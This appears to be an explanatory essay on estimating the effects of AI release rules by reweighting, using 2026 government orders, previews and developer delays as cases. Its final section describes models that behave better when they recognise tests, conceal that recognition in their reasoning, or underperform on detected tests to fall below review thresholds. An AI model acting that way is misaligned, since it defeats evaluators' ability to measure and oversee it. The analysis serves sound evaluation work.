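An analyst rarely has data from the regime that a policymaker asks about. Sometimes it is possible to adjust an estimate from another regime by reweighting it. Suppose that losing access to a model lowers a person's productivity by 1 point if they have a substitute and by 8 points if they don't (both numbers are invented). In a regime where 90 percent of people have a substitute, the average loss is

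0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 points

In a regime where only 40 percent have one, it is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 points

The effect on each kind of person is the same in both regimes, but the average is three times as large in the second. In general,

average effect in the new regime = Σ (group's share in the new regime) × (effect on the group)

With individual records, the analyst gets the same answer by weighting each person by their group's share in the new regime divided by its share in the old one. If the records cover 1,000 people from the old regime, each of the 900 with a substitute gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each of the 100 without one gets a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. The result depends mostly on those 100 people, and if outcomes vary equally in both groups, it is about as precise as an estimate from 265 people in the new regime.

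This resembles the inverse-probability estimator for an AI gate, except that the weights correct for a different mix of people instead of a different mix of decisions. It also needs overlap, meaning that the old regime must include people both with and without a substitute. If everyone in the old regime had a substitute, the analyst would know that their loss is 1 point but nothing about the loss for people without one. Even if that second loss were known to lie between 1 and 20 points, the average loss in the second regime could be anything from 1.0 to 12.4 points. Hua's estimates for Fable 5 have this weakness, because the developers in that study could fall back on Opus 4.8.

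### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can also give a precise but wrong answer. In each case below, the analyst expects a loss of 5.2 points.

| What the analyst missed | Actual average loss |
|---|---|
| People without a substitute in the new regime are mostly hospitals, which lose 15 points each | 9.4 |
| The new rule also delays the substitutes, so people who have one lose 4 points instead of 1 | 6.4 |
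| People prepare for the new rule, and 70 percent have a substitute when it takes effect | 3.1 |

To avoid the error with hospitals, the analyst would have to divide people by type of organisation as well as by access to a substitute. In general, the analyst has to record every characteristic that changes the effect and is more common under one regime than another. Nobody can confirm from the old data alone that the list of characteristics is complete.

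When substitutes are also delayed, more detailed records would not prevent the error, because the effect on each group has changed. This is likely whenever an analyst uses one developer's delay to predict the effects of a rule for all developers, since the rule would delay rivals' models too.

The error in the last row comes from treating the share of people with a substitute as fixed by the regime, when people can change it. The share tends to rise over time as capabilities become cheaper to copy, so the analyst has to forecast it for a particular date.

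In the bargaining example, reweighting outcomes from the old regime could not have produced the payoffs of 0.52 and 0.46. Under the old rules, Alice used a Llama model and Bob used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and records of those games do not show how Claude would do against Gemini 2.0 Flash under different rules. Shapira and colleagues could calculate those payoffs only because the benchmark had already tested every pair of models under every set of rules. No equivalent data exist for the AI industry, which has not operated under every possible release rule.

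### Several regimes in one year

US practice in 2026 shows how quickly the surrounding rules can change.

| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Selected defenders got Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 12 June | All users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after a US government order |
| 26 June | A small group of partners got GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
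| 9 July | The public got GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after the government approved |
| 28 September | OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after its researchers raised safety concerns |
| 30 November | Anthropic disclosed a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic |

The White House order of 2 June was supposed to make this process more regular. Under its voluntary framework, developers and the government would jointly choose the trusted partners who get a covered model after the government's 30 days of early access. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

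Voluntary participation also makes the results hard to apply under other regimes. If only the most careful developers submit their models and reviewers find few problems, a compulsory review might still find many more, because it would include less careful developers. Reweighting could not correct for this, because the records would contain no reviews of those developers' models.

The government suspended Fable 5 ten days after the order. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the order provided no legal basis for the suspension, which was an export-control measure, and that OpenAI's later delay rested on voluntary agreements. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a law on the subject, the government has to improvise with such powers and companies cannot know what to expect.

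The effect of a voluntary rule can depend heavily on what companies think will happen if they refuse. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million by agreeing to a delay and $100 million if the government shut its model down. If the developer cares only about these losses, and agreeing removes the risk of a shutdown, it will agree whenever it puts the chance of a shutdown after a refusal above 10 percent. The suspension of Fable 5 may have raised that estimate for every American developer, even though it left the text of the June order unchanged. Whether the suspension influenced OpenAI is unknown.

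OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government of their participation. It calls this a short-term step and objects to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, among others. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the partners as around 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI's statement does not mention approval of individual partners, but TechCentral reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government picking the customers. Who chose the partners matters to an evaluator because OpenAI might favour the customers who gain most from the model, while officials might favour those who pose the least risk.

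The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. Quartz (2026) reported that the public rollout began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Those 13 days do not count as a first trial of the June order, because the order's 30 days come before trusted partners get a model and the preview came after they had it. Agencies also had until 1 August to design the order's framework, so it was not yet due when the preview ended.

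The cost of the preview to the public probably changed while it was under way. For the first five days, Fable 5 was also unavailable. It came back on 1 July, so for the remaining eight days people could use it instead of GPT-5.6. If 40 percent of users had a good substitute in the first period and 90 percent in the second, the numbers from the earlier example give an average loss of

(5 × 5.2 + 8 × 1.7) / 13 ≈ 3.0 points

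The loss in the first five days would be three times as large as in the last eight, although OpenAI's restriction was the same throughout. The shares are invented, but an evaluator who used the 13-day average to predict the loss from the next preview would be assuming that another company's best model would again be offline for more than a third of that preview.

### What the developers' own delays changed

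By the autumn, the government was no longer the main source of delay. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model it was already using heavily for coding and other work (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and in September it decided to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The same month, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

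*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic was already taking on its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the main step as a six-week delay to a model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* instead reports several separate delays, and the passages Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay fit this account better.

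| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The public |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened monitoring | Anthropic's staff |
| Early training (pretraining) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Everyone who would eventually use that model |
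| Use of newly trained models in research on future models | 14 days | Anthropic's researchers |

An evaluator who counted all of these as release delays would misjudge their benefits and drawbacks. The pause in general release keeps a finished model from both attackers and ordinary users. The training delay takes nothing away from anyone today, and its main effect may be on what Anthropic and its rivals can do next year. Anthropic paused general release because its safeguards were not good enough, so comparing paused and unpaused models would run into the selection problem. It delayed training as a precaution, not in response to an incident, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

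Evaluators also struggle to establish what would have happened without a delay when only the developer knows its original plans. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November training date or will see when training starts. It also reports that Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. If so, rivals had time to react before the essay appeared, and a study comparing their behaviour before and after 30 November would miss part of the response.

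Even the length of the Mythos delay depends on what is counted. The defender-first window, during which selected defenders had a publicly known head start, lasted about nine weeks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held the model back for four months. The four-month figure is closer to how much time with the model the public lost, provided that Anthropic would otherwise have released it at the start of that period.

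How much users lose from a delay also depends on whether other developers wait. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

Amodei hopes that responsible practices at one company will spread to others through competition for staff and customers. An evaluation that held rivals' release rules fixed would leave out this intended benefit, just as holding the regulator's rules fixed would be a mistake in the bargaining example. But the benefit would be difficult to measure. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, which Altman had endorsed. However, several companies' models had broken into real organisations' systems during the preceding summer, and those incidents could have led OpenAI to the same decision without any example from Anthropic.

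Amodei would like Congress to turn some of these practices into law. According to Tech Trenches, his proposal would require frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait will provide some evidence about how such a rule works, but only for a shorter wait at a company that volunteered. Reweighting can't make up for the lack of data on longer waits or on companies that would have preferred not to wait.

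### Tests as a regime of their own

Many evaluations of release rules use test scores as inputs, for example to set the chance that an attacker finds a flaw. Testers decide which safeguards are on, what tools the model has and how long it can work. A score therefore depends on the test regime, which may not match any regime in which people will use the model.

In July 2026, British and American government institutes compared the open-weight model Kimi K3 with leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so the results do not show how those models perform as released to customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting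 the attacks.

Which score to use depends on the question. For a spy agency that might steal a closed model's weights, the relevant score is the one measured without safeguards. An ordinary criminal with a paid account has to get past the safeguards, and might achieve more with Kimi K3 than with a closed model that scored much higher without them. An analyst who relied on the published gap between the two models might wrongly conclude that this criminal could use the closed model as a substitute for Kimi K3.

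OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did not build a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself under the conditions tested, but similarly warns that no evaluation can cover every product configuration or real-world workflow.

A further problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe signs of such recognition. The following invented numbers show how much it could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 0.2 percent of tasks that it takes for tests and in 2 percent of all others. It recognises 8,000 out of 10,000 tests. Testers see 16 incidents in those and 40 in the remaining 2,000, which gives an overall rate of 0.56 percent. In real use, the model mistakes only 5 percent of tasks for tests, so the rate is

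0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.91 percent

The test understates the problem by a factor of more than three. The calculation is the same as for people with and without substitutes. Testers who knew which tests the model had recognised could correct the estimate by reweighting. This correction fails if the model recognises every test, because the testers then have no record of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. It also fails if the unrecognised tests are unusually simple.

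Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the model may not mention it. If testers find such signs in only 6,000 of the 8,000 recognised tests, they wrongly count the other 2,000 as unrecognised. The unrecognised group then has 44 incidents in 4,000 tests, a rate of 1.1 percent instead of 2, and the corrected estimate is about 1.06 percent, little more than half the true figure. OpenAI tests how well its models can control what they write in their reasoning, since a model with little control is less able to hide something there. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 1.3 percent of the time on long passages of reasoning, but this was three times the rate for GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

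The error can also make a model look more dangerous. A cybersecurity test prompts the model to attack, so it may attack more readily than in ordinary use. A model that performs worse when it detects a test, however, would appear less capable than it is. Under the June order, it could then fall below the threshold for a covered model and go to the public without the early review.

A limited preview provides evidence from real use. OpenAI, for example, planned to use the GPT-5.6 preview to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Trusted partners give a developer good information about mistaken refusals but much less about misuse, because a preview excludes the people most likely to attempt it.
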